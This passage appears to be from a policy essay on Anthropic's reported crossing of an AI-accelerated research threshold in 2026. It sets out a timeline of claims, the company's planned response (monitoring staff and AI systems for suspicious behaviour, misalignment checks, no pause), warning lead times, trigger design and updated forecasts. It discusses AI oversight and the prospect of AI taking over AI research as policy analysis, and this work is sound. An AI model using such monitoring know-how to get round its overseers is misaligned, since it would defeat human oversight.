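| August | Anthropic, in public | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of two |
| August | Anthropic, in a private report quoted by Brinsa | Just under two, though more than two is plausible |
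| 2 November | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | It is plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic seems to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

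METR found an earlier crossing plausible, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. The last two rows are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

By late November the argument was mostly about when Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and outsiders can't settle it. The company has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

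Anthropic announced its decision in an amended prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for a sale of about 801 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important risks, which may be why Anthropic announced the decision there. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

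The planned response is mostly closer supervision. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic checks for misalignment. The plans that Zinner describes don't include a pause. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A regulator is unlikely to require more. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Anthropic is therefore bound by this trigger but also decides when it has been met and what should follow.

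### Do such warnings come early enough?

A trigger is useful only if people notice the event and respond before the danger arrives:

time from event to danger > delay in noticing + lead time of the response

It can take a long time to notice that progress has accelerated. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they measure. A benchmark score, for example, reflects research that the company finished before it tested the model.

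If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. If AI takes over AI research at the end of 2027, the announcement on 10 November 2026 left nearly 14 months to respond. That is enough time for better monitoring and perhaps for a state law like California's SB 53. If AI takes over the research in mid-2027, the announcement left less than eight months, and the state law would come too late. A law as complex as the EU's AI Act would come too late in either case.

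Forecasts can give more warning than observations, so it makes sense for Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it observes. But forecasts are harder to check, so a company could lower its forecasts slightly to justify delay or raise them slightly to attract attention.

Planners could also set the trigger lower. Suppose the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Planners who want ten months' notice before progress reaches twice its normal speed should then act at 1.25 times. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different analyses of Anthropic's benchmark results put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A trigger at 1.25 could easily go off by mistake, so it should lead to cheap, reversible steps, such as hiring auditors or drafting a law. Planners can save expensive steps for a higher trigger.

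Better measurement would shorten the delay. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s, and want companies to use a common format to track how far AI has automated their research. A company may hesitate to do this if its rivals don't, because a high figure could attract regulators. A government could solve that problem by requiring all companies to report the same figures every month.

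### Does the November evidence weaken Ord's case?

The evidence weakens Ord's dates more than his method. In March he gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If the findings at Anthropic are three times as likely in worlds where it arrives that soon as in worlds where it doesn't, that chance rises to 43%. If they are ten times as likely, it rises to 71%. Even then, there is a 29% chance that it arrives later, and a plan that ignored this would be a large gamble.

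There is good reason to doubt that the factor is as high as ten. METR studied a single company, using mostly tasks with clear answers, while Ord's threshold concerns scientific and technological progress worldwide.

The findings weaken his argument from disagreement, which works best when the people who disagree have similar evidence. Anthropic's staff and METR's investigators have now seen data that other forecasters have not, so it would be reasonable to give their views more weight. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to put it together. They don't have a narrow timeline either, even with access to the data.

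Experts' surprise is another reason for humility. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, even though he already thought early arrival quite likely. If someone who follows the subject so closely can be that wrong within a year, the next surprise could also be large and might be in the other direction.

The case for Ord's advice to specialists has weakened most. In March, a field that put most of its effort into the next five years might have been focusing too much on a 20% chance of arrival in that period. With the chance at 43% or more, and early work having extra influence, the same allocation looks reasonable. His advice to governments has become more urgent, because they had prepared too little even for a 20% chance.
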